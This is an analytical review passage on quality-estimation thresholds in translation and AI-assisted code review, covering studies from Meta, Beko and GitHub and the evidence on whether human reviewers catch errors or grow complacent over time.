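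Dzeguze, in *Quality estimation is not solved its just included*, recommends tracking how many errors a QE system misses that people later catch. But once a threshold is in place, nobody reviews the segments that pass it, which contain those errors. To find them, a company has to send a reviewer a large random sample of the approved segments. If 10,000 segments skip review each month and a check of 200 finds no errors, the 10,000 could still include up to about 150 bad segments, at the usual 95% confidence level.

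### Thresholds for code changes

Missed errors are easier to trace in software because faulty code can cause a failure that engineers investigate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets some changes go live without human review. A change must satisfy fixed rules, score low enough on predicted risk of causing an incident, and pass a review by a language model that is at least 8 out of 10 confident. The system has examined over 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use.

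Engineers reversed these low-risk changes a third as often as other changes, and the low-risk changes caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. Most of that difference may arise because the changes were selected for being low-risk. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviewed them. To find out what human review adds, Meta would have to send a random share of the low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

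Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. This is relevant evidence, although the experts were judging in hindsight. Meta also relaxed the risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes qualified, up from 25%. Adams and colleagues say that this did not reduce safety, but they give incident rates only for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether incidents became more common afterwards. Their claim that the median time to complete a change fell by "over 330%" is impossible as stated.

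In this system, an automated source of changes qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. A translation company could apply the same rule to a client account or a language, but only if somebody reported the errors.

### Two companies' views on highlights

Companies disagree about whether editors should see scores or highlights on the text they do review. Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* reports two companies' responses to the results of *QE4PE*. Adam Bittlingmayer, the head of ModelFront, said that translators should work "without distractions or biases". ModelFront's customers use its scores to let segments skip editing. Ricardo Rei of Unbabel, who helped to develop xCOMET, said that highlights had improved the quality of his company's translations. Unbabel was selling what Slator called the only commercial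 product that marked error spans.

Each man therefore recommended what his company sells, and Rei gave no figures. He said that Unbabel had no data yet on editing time and that highlights worked badly on marketing texts, where free translations trigger false flags. For difficult material, Unbabel shows only its model's high-confidence highlights, which should reduce distraction but leaves more errors unmarked.

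### Automated comments in code review

Software companies keep better records of what people do with a signal, because developers have to respond to each comment on their code. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied three projects at Beko, a home appliance maker, where a tool based on GPT-4 commented on every proposed change. Developers had to label each comment before they could complete the change. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments as resolved, meaning they had followed the suggestion, and 21.3% as "won't fix". The share resolved ranged from 55% to 90% across the projects.

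The "resolved" labels may overstate how often developers followed the advice. Cihan and colleagues counted 157 later revisions to the code, or one for every six or seven resolved comments. One revision can deal with several comments, but a developer in a hurry could mark comments "resolved" just to clear the list.

Other tools have similar or lower rates. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that developers resolved 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, while *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate of about 40% for a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted more often on comments that were short or consisted largely of code, and that experienced contributors acted on comments less often than newcomers did.

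None of these figures measures defects. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggestion, closing a discussion and repairing a fault are different outcomes. A developer may also accept a harmless but pointless suggestion because that takes less time than arguing with it. The developers in Tufano's study, for instance, kept most of GPT-4's comments but found no more of the planted problems.

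The tool at Beko also made extra work for developers. It left an average of 3.65 comments on each change, and developers rejected about one of them. Human reviewers averaged 0.31 comments per change before the tool was introduced and 0.28 afterwards, so it did not noticeably replace their work. The average time to complete a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but it fell by half in one project and rose by half or more in the other two. Such large shifts in opposite directions suggest that much else was changing in these projects, and there was no comparison group without the tool.

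### What translators asked for

Moorkens and O'Brien (2013), in *User Attitudes to the Post-Editing Interface*, asked translators what they wanted from their software, at a time when hardly any translators had used a quality signal. Of those who answered the question, 79% said they wanted to see confidence scores for machine translations. Of these, 73% preferred a percentage, like the fuzzy match scores they already knew, and 24% preferred colours.

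It is easy to agree to a feature in a survey. When translators were asked in an open question what their tools lacked, they suggested improvements such as better search functions and a way to stop the machine from repeating errors they had already corrected. Moorkens and O'Brien don't mention confidence scores among the suggestions. In addition, 59% wanted an uncluttered screen, which is hard to combine with additional marks. The sample came through translation companies, mainly in the software business, and 29 participants had never corrected machine translation. In *Towards Intelligent Post-Editing Interfaces*, a fuller report based on 231 complete responses, O'Brien and Moorkens acknowledge that participants couldn't try the proposed features, which didn't exist yet.

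People who have used signals are less enthusiastic on the whole. Few of the professionals who worked with highlights in the study by Sarti and colleagues thought the highlights had helped them find errors. The students Liu and colleagues interviewed were more positive about grades for whole sentences, which are closer to what the 2013 translators had requested. The groups differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that experience turns people against signals.

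The Beko developers, who used their tool every day, were fairly satisfied with it. Of the 22 who answered a general survey, 14 saw a minor improvement in code quality. Three thought the tool had slowed development down and ten thought it had sped it up, although changes were taking longer to complete on average. The developers may have liked the tool more than translators like highlights because a written comment explains what might be wrong. However, one developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

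### Changes over months

That kind of complacency may take months to develop, so experiments lasting an hour or two can easily miss it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half, when they also wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall.

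Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers have to explain an objection and can approve a change without comment, so more approvals would mean fewer comments even if everyone read as carefully as before. The AI agents were also updated during those months and may have written better code. The data don't record the faults that reviewers let through, so they can't show whether the reviewers' growing trust was justified. The reviewers also had no quality scores or highlights, so the study is only indirect evidence about how people get used to such signals.

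Translation platforms could provide more direct evidence by recording how many editors switch highlights off, and how soon. Neither Tamchyna nor Rei gives such figures. The figures would still be ambiguous, since an editor might switch highlights off because they are inaccurate or because the translations have improved.

A company can solve part of this problem by randomly choosing who sees a signal. Meta did this for five weeks in 2024, in the first trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, so it could be confident that the AI's proposed corrections slowed reviewers down. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's correction as well as their colleague's code. But five weeks was probably too short to show whether reviewers would eventually have checked the corrections less carefully.
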